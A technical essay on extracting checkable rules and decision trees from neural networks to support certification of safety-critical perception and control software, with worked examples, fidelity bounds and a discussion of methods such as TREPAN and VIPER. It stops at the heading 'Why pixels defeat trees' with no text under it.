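# Extracting checkable rules from learned perception for certifying safety-critical software

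## What certifiers ask of software, and what an extracted rule is

Rule extraction methods derive explicit if-then statements from a trained neural network. Researchers developed them to make networks easier to understand. They also interest certifiers of safety-critical software (software whose failure can injure or kill), because certification in aviation and medicine relies on written requirements that an engineer can compare with the program. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody writes down requirements for its individual decisions. This problem is most serious for perception networks, which turn raw sensor data such as a camera image into a label or an estimate.

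One example of safety-critical perception is a camera system that helps an aircraft land. *LARD* (2023), which introduces a set of landing images for training such systems, gives two reasons for building them: existing landing aids are expensive to install and maintain, and a pilot flying alone may be too busy to do everything the last phase of a landing demands. A network in the system has to find the runway in each image, whether the runway is a speck on the horizon or fills the frame. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) specifies the operational design domain for this task, which is the declared range of conditions in which the network has to work. The runway has distinctive markings and is fully visible, only one runway lies within the approach cone, and the aircraft flies in clear daylight without fog. A comparable detector in *Formal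 and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) outputs a box around the runway, a confidence score and the positions of the runway's corners. It may fail on at most one approach in ten thousand.

A certifier can read the design domain, the failure budget, the instructions for labelling the images, and the source code, which is short and mostly multiplication and addition. But the detector's behaviour depends on several million numbers, called weights, that a training algorithm set. If the detector puts its box around a motorway, no document states the condition under which it does so.

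### What conventional assurance asks for

The main software standard in aviation is DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued the same content as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way to show that airborne software complies with the regulations. An applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the software's level, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

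The level depends on the worst effect a failure could have. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, level E covers software with no effect on safety, and the number of objectives falls from A to E. The same network can need different levels depending on how it is used. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a camera network that reads airport signs. The network needs level D if its output is only displayed to a pilot who keeps full control, level C if it can trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking, and level B or A, depending on the aircraft, if the aircraft uses its output to taxi by itself.

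Suppose a requirement is that the software must sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. DO-178C requires traceability in both directions, so an engineer must be able to trace that requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. The standard also requires structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run, which is meant to expose code that no requirement accounts for. From level C upwards, the tests must run every statement, as Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* explains. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for the landing gear warning: low with gear up (warning), high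 with gear up (silence), and low with gear down (silence).

DO-178C does not explain why meeting its objectives should make software safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA. In their reconstruction for level D, the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety if the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine what the whole system needs and the executable code satisfies those requirements. Either condition can fail alone. For example, a program may meet its requirements perfectly and still do the wrong thing because the requirements were wrong. From level C upward, the standard also has objectives for low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. Holloway and Graydon often found no stated reason why meeting a given group of objectives should suffice, so even the conventional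 method relies on convention and experience at some points.

Medical devices have a similar standard, IEC 62304, which serves as a reference for compliance in the European Union and the United States. Its safety classes are lettered in the opposite order, from least to most severe. According to MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?*, class A software cannot injure anyone, class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and class C software could cause death or serious injury. Every class needs a requirements analysis and system tests. According to a MathWorks table, classes B and C also need an architectural design and verification of individual units, and only class C needs a detailed design. Traceability links requirements to tests and to risk controls, the measures a manufacturer takes against each identified hazard.

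### What training breaks

Some written requirements still apply when the software is a neural network. Dmitriev and colleagues specified that the images for their sign reader should come from three named airports, in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at distances of 10 to 16 metres, from a camera between 1.0 and 1.9 metres above the ground. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) translates the conditions of a landing into properties of individual images, so that an engineer can verify whether a dataset contains what it should. These requirements apply to the examples. The detailed level of requirements has no counterpart, since nobody specifies what the network should do with a particular patch of grey in an image.

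Traceability also fails. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider it practically impossible to map automatically tuned weights to specific functions. Structural coverage is still achievable but loses its meaning, because a network's code has hardly any branches and nearly every statement runs on every image. The same paper cites an experiment in which one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage.

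A perception network with frozen weights, run in a controlled environment, gives the same output for the same image every time. Its success is statistical, in that it finds the runway in some share of images and nobody can tell from the weights which images those are. Critics sometimes object that networks are not deterministic. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes this objection, quoting a report by the European regulator EASA and the company Daedalean that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The quotation is right, but it doesn't support the objection, which is mostly wrong for perception. The paper's example of varying output is random sampling, which is a feature of systems that generate text.

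Engineers have found ways around the gap at the lower levels. At level D the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply, so Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements, and the missing trace does not prevent compliance. For level C, the later sign-reading study used two networks of different design, which different people trained on images from different flight simulators. A safety monitor compares their outputs and blocks them when they disagree, so each network needs only level D. There is no agreed route above level C. EUROCAE and the American body SAE International are writing ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aviation. Its first issue stops at level C, according to their slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The standard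 builds on learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence that errors in the training process were found and corrected and that the network generalises.

None of these measures makes the network's decisions readable. Rule extraction is an attempt to do that, and regulators know of it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) mentions it among the explanation techniques that could help an applicant meet EASA's guidance.

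### What a rule is

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, gives a compact definition. Write N for the network, x for an input and N(x) for the corresponding output. A rule is a statement of the form

φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x))

where φ is a condition on the input and ψ a condition on the output. The rule holds for N if every x that satisfies φ leads to an output that satisfies ψ. A single exception breaks it. The landing-gear requirement has this form too, which is the reason to hope that extracted rules could stand where requirements are missing.

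The conditions in a rule vary in complexity. Wurm's "propositional" rules require each input value to lie in an interval, such as a distance between 1,000 and 2,000 metres. "Oblique" rules allow weighted sums, such as x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3. An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of its N conditions hold, such as three of five. An ideal set of rules would be correct, determine the output for every input, be small, and come from an efficient algorithm. Keeping the set small deserves more emphasis than it usually gets, because ten thousand correct rules are about as hard to read as the network's weights.

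For perception the important question is what φ talks about.

Conditions on inputs suit a network with a few physically meaningful inputs, such as distances and speeds. They don't suit a camera network, whose inputs are pixels. A rule that begins "if pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.6" may describe the network accurately, but no reviewer can judge whether the network should behave that way.

Conditions on **internal activations** apply to the numbers that the network's neurons produce for a given input. If h(x) is the activations of one layer, the condition becomes φ(h(x)), for example "neuron 12 is positive and neuron 40 is zero". Because x determines h(x), this is still a condition on the image, and it can pick out a set of images that nobody could describe pixel by pixel. A computer can test the condition very quickly, but a person needs to do further work to find out what the images have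 in common.

Conditions on **named concepts** use properties that people have names for, such as "threshold markings visible". They read like requirements but are ambiguous, because the phrase may refer to the markings on the real runway or to the network's estimate that markings are visible. An engineer might prove a rule about the estimate by analysing the software, but checking whether the estimate agrees with the runway requires test images and human labels.

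In the early 1990s, researchers extracted rules from small networks whose inputs already had names. In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik put hand-written rules into a network, trained it on DNA sequences and extracted refined rules in M-of-N form. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) counts 132 methods for getting symbolic knowledge out of learned models and 117 for putting it in. Deep image networks lack the named inputs that the early methods relied on, so some researchers attached named concepts to features inside the network. Others built neuro-symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to facts supplied by a learned network, such as "red light ahead".

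### Three uses of a rule

A rule can serve as a *description* of the network. The network keeps running unchanged, and the rule is added to the evidence the certifier reads. The rule therefore needs to match the network's behavior, including its faults.

An extracted rule can also serve as a *monitor* beside the network, checking each output during operation and raising an alarm or blocking the output if it fails. The sign reader's safety monitor uses a rule of this kind, though people wrote it by hand. An output passes if both networks report the same sign and their boxes overlap by at least 0.32 of the area they jointly cover. A monitor needs evidence about both missed errors and false alarms. Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, which addresses false alarms. The threshold alone doesn't show how often both networks agree on the wrong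 sign, which is the dangerous case.

Finally, rules can be a *replacement*, where the engineer discards the network and the rules become the software. DO-178C then applies much as written, because engineers can trace each rule and test its branch. The rules have to be correct, whether or not they agree with the old network. With camera images, the replacement can only be partial, because something still has to turn pixels into the facts that the rules use.

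### Measuring rules on ten images

An invented example may help distinguish the measures for rules, which are easy to confuse. It has one rule, "if the image contains two converging edges with painted stripes between them, the network outputs *runway*", and a default, by which the rules give *no runway* in all other cases.

| | Image | Rule applies | Rules | Network | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
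| 1 | Runway, 3 km away | yes | runway | runway | runway |
| 2 | Runway, 500 m away | yes | runway | runway | runway |
| 3 | Motorway with lane markings | yes | runway | runway | no runway |
| 4 | Taxiway, seen from the ground | yes | runway | no runway | no runway |
| 5 | Canal with straight banks | no | no runway | runway | no runway |
| 6 | Runway under snow | no | no runway | no runway | runway |
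| 7 | Forest | no | no runway | no runway | no runway |
| 8 | Ploughed field | no | no runway | no runway | no runway |
| 9 | Lake | no | no runway | no runway | no runway |
| 10 | Village | no | no runway | no runway | no runway |

*Coverage* is the share of inputs to which the rule applies, here 4 of 10, or 40%. *Precision* is the share of those covered inputs on which the rule's conclusion holds. The network outputs *runway* on three of the four, so precision is 75%. *Fidelity* is the share of all inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. They differ on the taxiway and the canal, so fidelity is 80%. *Accuracy* is the share of outputs that match the truth. The rules are wrong on images 3, 4 and 6, and the network is wrong on 3, 5 and 6, so both score 70%. A rule is *sound* if it has no exception anywhere in the stated region of inputs, tested or not. The taxiway is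 an exception, so this rule is unsound.

The rules for the motorway are faithful to the network but reproduce its mistake, while those for the canal give the right answer where the network does not. Which is worse depends on how the rules are used. If they are meant to describe the network, the motorway is a success, because the certifier learns from the rule that lane markings between converging edges can pass for a runway. The canal is a failure, because the rules hide a real fault in the network. If the rules are meant to replace the network, the canal is the success and the motorway is the failure.

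The example also fits the argument that Holloway and Graydon reconstructed. Fidelity and soundness concern the link between the rules and the software. The argument has a separate premise, that the rules are what the aircraft needs. Extraction cannot establish this premise, because rules copied from a network will repeat the network's mistakes, so a person has to read the motorway rule and reject it.

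An engineer could repair the rule by adding the condition "and the aircraft is above 100 feet", which excludes the taxiway. Coverage drops to 30%, while precision on the ten images in the table rises to 100% and fidelity rises to 90%. The repaired rule might be sound, but testing it on ten images, or even ten million, cannot prove that, because fidelity and precision measured on a sample are only estimates for inputs outside it.

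Researchers use these terms differently. For object detectors, precision normally means the share of the network's detections that are correct, which here would be two of four. Wurm points out that "fidelity" often refers to agreement with the training data rather than with the network, so interpreting a published figure requires checking what the researchers compared.

### Searching for a counterexample

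Establishing soundness requires a proof, which a program called a solver can sometimes provide. To check that φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)) for every x, the solver searches for an x that satisfies φ while N(x) violates ψ. If it finds one, the rule is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it exhausts the possibilities without finding one, the rule is sound.

What makes an exhaustive search possible is the structure of common networks. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"). Once the solver fixes which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which a computer solves quickly. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

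N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

and the proposed rule "if 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, then N(x) ≥ −0.5". There are four patterns to try:

- Both neurons off: only x = 0 qualifies, and the output is 0.
- First on, second off: x lies between 0 and 1, and the output is x, which is positive.
- First off, second on: impossible, since x would have to be at most 0 and also greater than 1.
- Both on: the output is 2 − x, which falls below −0.5 once x exceeds 2.5.

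The solver returns a counterexample such as x = 3, where the output is −1. If the engineer narrows the condition to 0 ≤ x ≤ 2.5, the same search finds none, and the narrower rule is sound.

Each added neuron doubles the number of possible activation patterns, so two neurons give four and a hundred give more than 10³⁰. Practical solvers rule out large groups of patterns at once, but Wurm proves that checking rules of this kind on ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. A counterexample can be confirmed quickly once found, but no known method guarantees a quick answer when none exists. Wurm also finds that checking a set of rules for contradictions, as a certifier would also do for written requirements, is at least as hard.

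The runway detector poses a problem even before computing time becomes an issue, because the solver needs φ as a formula. "Every pixel lies within 2% of its brightness in this photograph" is a formula, but a proof under that condition covers only images very close to that one photograph. The operational design domain contains the condition "The image shows a runway in clear daylight", which nobody knows how to write in terms of pixels.

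## Decision trees fitted to neural networks

One of the oldest ways to extract rules from a network is to fit a decision tree to its outputs. A decision tree is a flowchart of tests. An input enters at the top (the root), each internal node sends it left or right by a test such as "age above 50", and the leaf it reaches gives the output. Each path from root to leaf is an if-then rule. Every input follows exactly one path, so the rules cover all inputs and cannot contradict one another. Researchers call a tree that imitates a network a surrogate.

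### Growing a tree by querying the network

An ordinary tree-learning program works from a fixed table of examples. Each split divides the table, so a node four levels down may have only a handful of examples from which to choose its test. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, got round this with an algorithm named TREPAN. It uses the trained network as an oracle, meaning that the program can submit any input, real or invented, and record the output. It needs no access to the weights. The steps are:

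1. Run the network on its training examples and replace their labels with the network's outputs.
2. Begin with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
3. Pick the leaf to split next. The score for a leaf n is reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), the estimated share of inputs that arrive there times the share of those on which tree and network disagree. The highest score goes first.
4. Collect at least 1,000 examples at that leaf. If too few training examples reach it, invent more that satisfy every test on the path and query the network for their outputs.
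5. Find the single test that best separates the network's classes, then try to improve it by growing it into an M-of-N test, such as two of three conditions.
6. Leave a new leaf unsplit if the sample shows with high confidence that nearly all inputs there get the same output. Stop altogether at 15 internal nodes.

Craven and Shavlik tested their method, TREPAN, on four datasets, using networks with at most 40 hidden neurons. The trees matched the network's output on 95.9% of test examples for the voting records of US members of Congress, 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and 85.7% for promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. The trees had 9 to 12 internal nodes on average. On the protein data, C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree from the original labels, produced a tree with 155 internal nodes that was slightly less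 accurate than TREPAN's. A tree can evidently learn more from a network's outputs than from the data used to train the network, since on heart disease the network was right on 84.5% of patients, TREPAN's tree on 81.8% and C4.5's tree on 71.0%.

The promoter tree classified 87.6% of test examples correctly, a higher rate than its agreement with the network. It is therefore a decent replacement for the network but a rather poor description of how the network behaves.

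TREPAN has a weakness in step 4, where it draws each feature of an invented example separately, using that feature's distribution in the training data. It may therefore combine the age of a 30-year-old with the arteries of an 80-year-old. The tree then uses up nodes matching the network's outputs for unrealistic patients.

### Better sampling, tested on medical tables

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) models the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and samples new examples from them, which preserves many of the correlations between input values. Older methods generated examples and discarded those that failed the tests on the path to a node, which left almost none at deep nodes. Bastani and colleagues instead calculate the distribution of each cluster restricted to inputs that pass those tests, and sample from that, so a deep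 node gets as many examples as the root. They prove that as the number of samples grows, the tree converges on the one that unlimited sampling would produce, but the proof does not establish how close that tree is to the network.

They compared their trees with those of CART, another standard tree-learning program, on three tables of medical data. For each table, the trees imitated both a neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote).

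| Table | Samples | Model imitated | Fidelity, extracted tree | Fidelity, CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Dermatology | 366 | network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Dermatology | 366 | forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | network | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |

The extracted trees score higher every time, though mostly by a small margin. These figures are F1 scores, not the percentage of cases on which the models agree. For two classes, F1 ignores the cases that both models classify as negative. If a network flags 10 patients in 100, and the tree flags eight of those and two others, the two models agree on 96 patients, but F1 is only 0.8. So the 0.842 for prostate cancer and TREPAN's 94.1% for heart disease don't show that the older method was better.

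A readable tree can expose a fault that accuracy figures don't show. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk if their records contained any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that the patients had recently seen a doctor, who may already have acted on the risk. A hospital that followed the model would stop preventive care for those patients. The researchers confirmed that the effect was present in both the forest and the data, and anyone who finds a suspicious rule in a surrogate should make the same check.

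Repeated extraction can produce different trees. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes data with 20,000 samples per split, two trees had the same test at corresponding nodes 67% of the time on average, compared with 25% for an older method. A certifier who studies one tree is therefore studying only one of several possible descriptions.

### Exact conversion

TREPAN and its successors use only a network's inputs and outputs. If the weights are available, a program can convert the network into rules that match it on every input.

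Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, do this for networks whose inputs are categories. Their toy network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. Each category is 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise, and the network has two hidden neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network outputs *ripe* when n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least zero. For a big red tomato, n₁ = 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and n₂ = 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so n₁ + n₂ − 1 = 1 and the output is *ripe*. A medium red tomato gives the same numbers. For a small red tomato or any yellow tomato, both neurons give 0 and the total is −1, so the output is not *ripe*. The network is therefore equivalent to the rule "if the tomato is red and either medium or big, it is ripe". NN2Rules finds such rules without trying every combination. It works forward through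 the layers and records, for each neuron, the categories for which it is on and the linear formula it then follows.

The real test used tiny networks with nine hidden neurons. The counts below are for rules that lead to a positive output. The shortened list keeps only rules that apply to at least one training example.

| Task | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list |
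|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Does a woman use contraception? | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Does a nursery admit a child? | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Is a car acceptable to a buyer? | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

A list of 12,802 rules about income is too long to expect anyone to review. It is this long partly because the method always tests the features in a fixed order, which breaks one natural rule into several narrow ones.

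Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, convert networks with numerical inputs into exact decision trees using a method they call EC-DT. Each node of the tree tests whether one ReLU neuron is on. A path through the tree fixes the on-off pattern of the whole network, which reduces the output to a linear formula. The program deletes paths whose conditions contradict each other. For networks of mostly ten hidden neurons, the average number of rules ranged from about 10 to 282, depending on the task. An exact tree can be smaller than an approximate one. On a task in which a simulated sheepdog drives sheep, the exact tree had 282 rules, while a tree built by the standard program C5 had 1,098 and matched the network on only 92.7% of inputs. C5 can only compare one variable with one threshold at a time, so it has to approximate a sloping boundary with many small steps.

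But the exact rules are much harder to read. One task was to decide whether a colour is human skin from its red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 255. A rule from C5 classifies a colour as skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. The corresponding EC-DT rule has eleven conditions, one of which is −0.47·B + 1.51·G + 0.04·R > −5.23.

Computing time is a harder limit. Nguyen and colleagues converted networks with 10, 20 and 30 hidden neurons, which took 2 seconds, 34 minutes and 24 days respectively. Each additional ten neurons multiplied the time by about a thousand, as expected if every neuron doubles the number of on-off patterns. At that rate, 40 neurons would take 65 years. Converting only the path that a single input follows takes a few milliseconds. The resulting rule is also exact, but it covers only inputs with the same on-off pattern. A readable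 description of a whole network of any useful size will be approximate.

### What a fidelity figure guarantees

An approximate tree still supports a limited guarantee about the network. Suppose the network decides when a car brakes, and the safety property is "if the obstacle is closer than 10 metres, the output is *brake*". Checking the tree is easy. An engineer goes through the leaves, skips those that an input with a distance below 10 metres cannot reach, and looks at whether all the others output *brake*. If they do, the tree satisfies the property on every input. Now take any input on which the network violates the property. The tree does not violate it there, so the two outputs must differ. Every violation by the network is therefore also a disagreement, which gives

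P(network violates the property) ≤ P(network and tree disagree) = 1 − fidelity.

A fidelity of 99% allows up to one violation in 100 inputs, and TREPAN's best result, 95.9%, would allow up to one in 24. The true rate may be much lower because many disagreements are harmless, such as when the network brakes at 15 metres and the tree does not.

The formula uses the true probability of disagreement, which tests can only estimate. Suppose an engineer runs n independent tests and sees no disagreement. If the true probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. One disagreement among the n tests raises this limit to about 4.7/n.

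It takes 300 tests without a disagreement to support a disagreement rate of one in 100, and 30,000 to support one in 10,000, which is the failure budget of the runway detector described earlier. Aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing by testing alone that disagreements are that rare would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, with none. The target applies to the aircraft's systems together with their backups, and DO-178C gives software a level instead of a failure rate, so no regulator would demand this of one tree. Still, 99% fidelity is very far from that target. If a camera takes ten images a second, the tree and the network disagree on 360 of the 36,000 images it takes each hour.

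The bound holds only if the tests are independent and the property concerns a single input. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 30,000 frames from one landing are closer to one independent test than to 30,000. Many safety properties also concern a whole run, such as "the car never leaves the lane". If the tree and the network start from the same position, they steer identically until they first disagree, so the probability that their runs differ is at most the number of steps times the disagreement rate along the tree's run. For 250 steps and a 1% disagreement rate, this limit is 2.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

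### Where the disagreements fall

Fidelity is an average over the test inputs, and few of those inputs may be dangerous. If an obstacle is closer than 10 metres in one input out of 1,000, a tree can match the network on 99.9% of inputs and still differ from it on every input with an obstacle that close. The bound allows one violation in 1,000 inputs, so it would hold even if the network never braked for these obstacles.

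One reason to expect something like this clustering is that TREPAN's score for choosing the next leaf to split favours leaves that many inputs reach. A leaf that receives 20% of inputs and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. A leaf that receives 0.1% of inputs and disagrees with the network on all of them scores only 0.001, so TREPAN would split it later, and the tree may reach its limit of 15 nodes first. Training data have the same bias, because they contain few examples of rare situations.

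Lal and Mithal measured fidelity separately on the test inputs that the network got wrong. They used a simplified version of TREPAN that learned only from the network's outputs on its training data and generated no new examples.

| Task | Fidelity, all test inputs | Fidelity, network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 95.1% | 38.5% |

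The figure for cars is striking, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only 13 errors, of which the tree reproduced five. Still, fidelity falls on all four tasks. Lal and Mithal suggest, plausibly, that networks tend to err where training examples are scarce or noisy, and that a tree trained on the same examples has little to learn from there. On a task with two classes, a tree that disagrees with a mistaken network is right, so the rules look better than the network and hide its fault, as with the canal in the earlier runway example. A certifier who reads the tree to find the network's mistakes will miss a disproportionate number of them.

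The practical remedy is to measure fidelity on safety-critical inputs as well as on average. An engineer who cares about obstacles within 10 metres should generate thousands of inputs containing them and report separately how often the tree agrees with the network on those inputs. This method covers only the dangers that someone has anticipated.

### Agreement in outputs and agreement in reasons

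A tree can agree with a network on every test example and still use different information. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, distinguish external fidelity, which is how well two models' outputs agree, from internal fidelity, which is how similarly the models reach those outputs. They write about forests, but the distinction also applies to networks. Internal fidelity is hard to measure. A common method ranks the input features by their importance to each model and calculates how well the two rankings correlate. This would detect a tree that relies on colour where the network relies on shape, but not a tree that uses the same features as the network in a different way.

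A decision tree can match a network on every test image but use a different rule, so the two may disagree when conditions change. Suppose that in all the test images runways have white markings and motorways have yellow ones. A tree that tests the colour of the markings and a network that responds to their shape would agree on all of these images, but they would disagree on a motorway with white markings.

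Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a stricter standard. They studied networks that receive a table with some labels missing and predict the missing labels without any further training. For each network they proposed a simple rule. The one for a model called TabPFNv2 is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by how much attention the network's layer 9 gives to each row. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the network's internal representations of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. They call such a rule a faithful surrogate if it passes four tests:

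- its predicted probabilities correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more, averaged over the datasets;
- its accuracy lies within three percentage points of the network's;
- its chosen labels agree with the network's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8, a measure that discounts agreement by chance;
- it survives an intervention on the network that preserves only the components the rule names.

The rules met the joint standard on 40 of 49 datasets for TabPFNv2 and on 43 of 49 for TabICLv2. A third model, Mitra, did not meet it because its rule's accuracy was 4.5 points too low. Biloš and colleagues say the cut-offs are conventional, and their intervention is more valuable evidence. When they made layer 9 of TabPFNv2 give equal attention to every row, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class, so a rule about layer 9 evidently concerns something the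 network depends on. The two models are about equally accurate, yet each one's rule lost 33 to 40 percentage points when applied to the other's representations.

Biloš and colleagues still decline to call their rules claims about internal computation, and describe them as simple, testable accounts of input and output. A decision tree over the inputs is even further from being a claim about internal computation. It refers to no component of the network, so the fourth test cannot apply to it.

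### Rudin's objection, and running the tree instead

Some researchers think fitting trees to neural networks is a mistake when decisions have high stakes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, because one that matched the original model everywhere would be the original model, and nobody would need the black box. If the explanation matches on 90% of inputs, a user who cannot tell which 10% it gets wrong cannot trust it. Anyone looking for a fault must also troubleshoot two models instead of one.

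Rudin also points out that a simple model can match another model's outputs while using different features, which is a failure of internal fidelity. One example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that the journalists had described their own model, and that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

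Rudin proposes using models that people can read in the first place, and considers it largely a myth that such models are less accurate on tables of meaningful features. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin also proposes, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proof that no readable model is similarly accurate.

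The argument is strong for medical tables and court records, but two of its steps are weaker than they look. First, an exact copy of a network can still be unreadable, as the 12,802 rules for income show, so an inexact explanation can be useful alongside it. Second, software can detect the inputs on which a surrogate fails by running both models and comparing their outputs. If a system acts only when the tree and the network agree, every action it takes has the properties that engineers proved for the tree. But the system must use its fallback whenever they disagree, which would happen about once every ten seconds at 99% fidelity and ten images a second.

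A more radical approach is to accept Rudin's conclusion and discard the network after training. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use an algorithm named VIPER to do this for controllers, which choose an action at every step. They train a network first because networks are easier to train well, use it to teach a tree, and then run only the tree. Any proof about the tree is therefore a proof about the software in operation, so the disagreement bound is no longer needed.

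VIPER records the network's positions and actions as it plays a game, then fits a decision tree to these records. Next, the tree plays and reaches positions that the network would have avoided. VIPER adds these positions to the records, along with the action the network would have taken in each, and fits a new tree. It repeats this process, 80 times in one experiment. The procedure comes from an older algorithm, DAGGER. VIPER's addition is to give more weight to positions where a wrong action would lower the future score more. The network estimates the future score for each action, and a position's weight is the difference between the estimated score for the position and the estimated score after the worst action.

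Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with a small example in which the controller that agrees more often with the best strategy performs worse. A corridor has a large prize down a side passage near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end, so the best strategy is to walk left and turn at the passage. A controller that always goes left agrees with this strategy everywhere except at the turn but wins nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but wins the smaller prize. In the video game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for DAGGER's.

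One extracted tree plays a toy version of Pong, in which the player only has to keep the ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The original network, which has 600 neurons according to a poster by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, and the 31-node tree both played perfectly in 50 trial games. The researchers then wrote the tree, the motion of the ball and the claim "the tree never loses" as one formula and gave it to a solver, which found a counterexample. If the ball starts close to the side of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Extraction had introduced this fault, which was absent from the network and had not shown up in the 50 games. The researchers added one node at the top of the tree with a safer action for this case, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

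A certifier could use nearly all of this: a program small enough to inspect, a stated property, a fault and an input that triggers it, a local repair and a proof. The network offers much less, because it passed on that one input but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether it fails on others.

Solvers also work faster on trees than on networks. For full Pong, the researchers lacked a formula for the game's motion, so they checked how far a position can change before the chosen action changes. This took under three seconds per position for the tree. For a comparable network, they used Reluplex, a neural-network solver its developers had tried on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

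The method depends on there being a small tree that approximates the network well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted controller performs poorly when no such tree exists, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER does not produce the best trees for their size. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored about 4% less than the network. A machine can still check a tree of that size easily, but it is far too large for a person to read. In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) change the network instead. During training they penalise connections between neurons, so that most weights end up near zero and each neuron responds to few inputs. The network's boundaries then line up with the single-variable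 tests that a tree can express, and smaller trees match it more closely.

### Why pixels defeat trees

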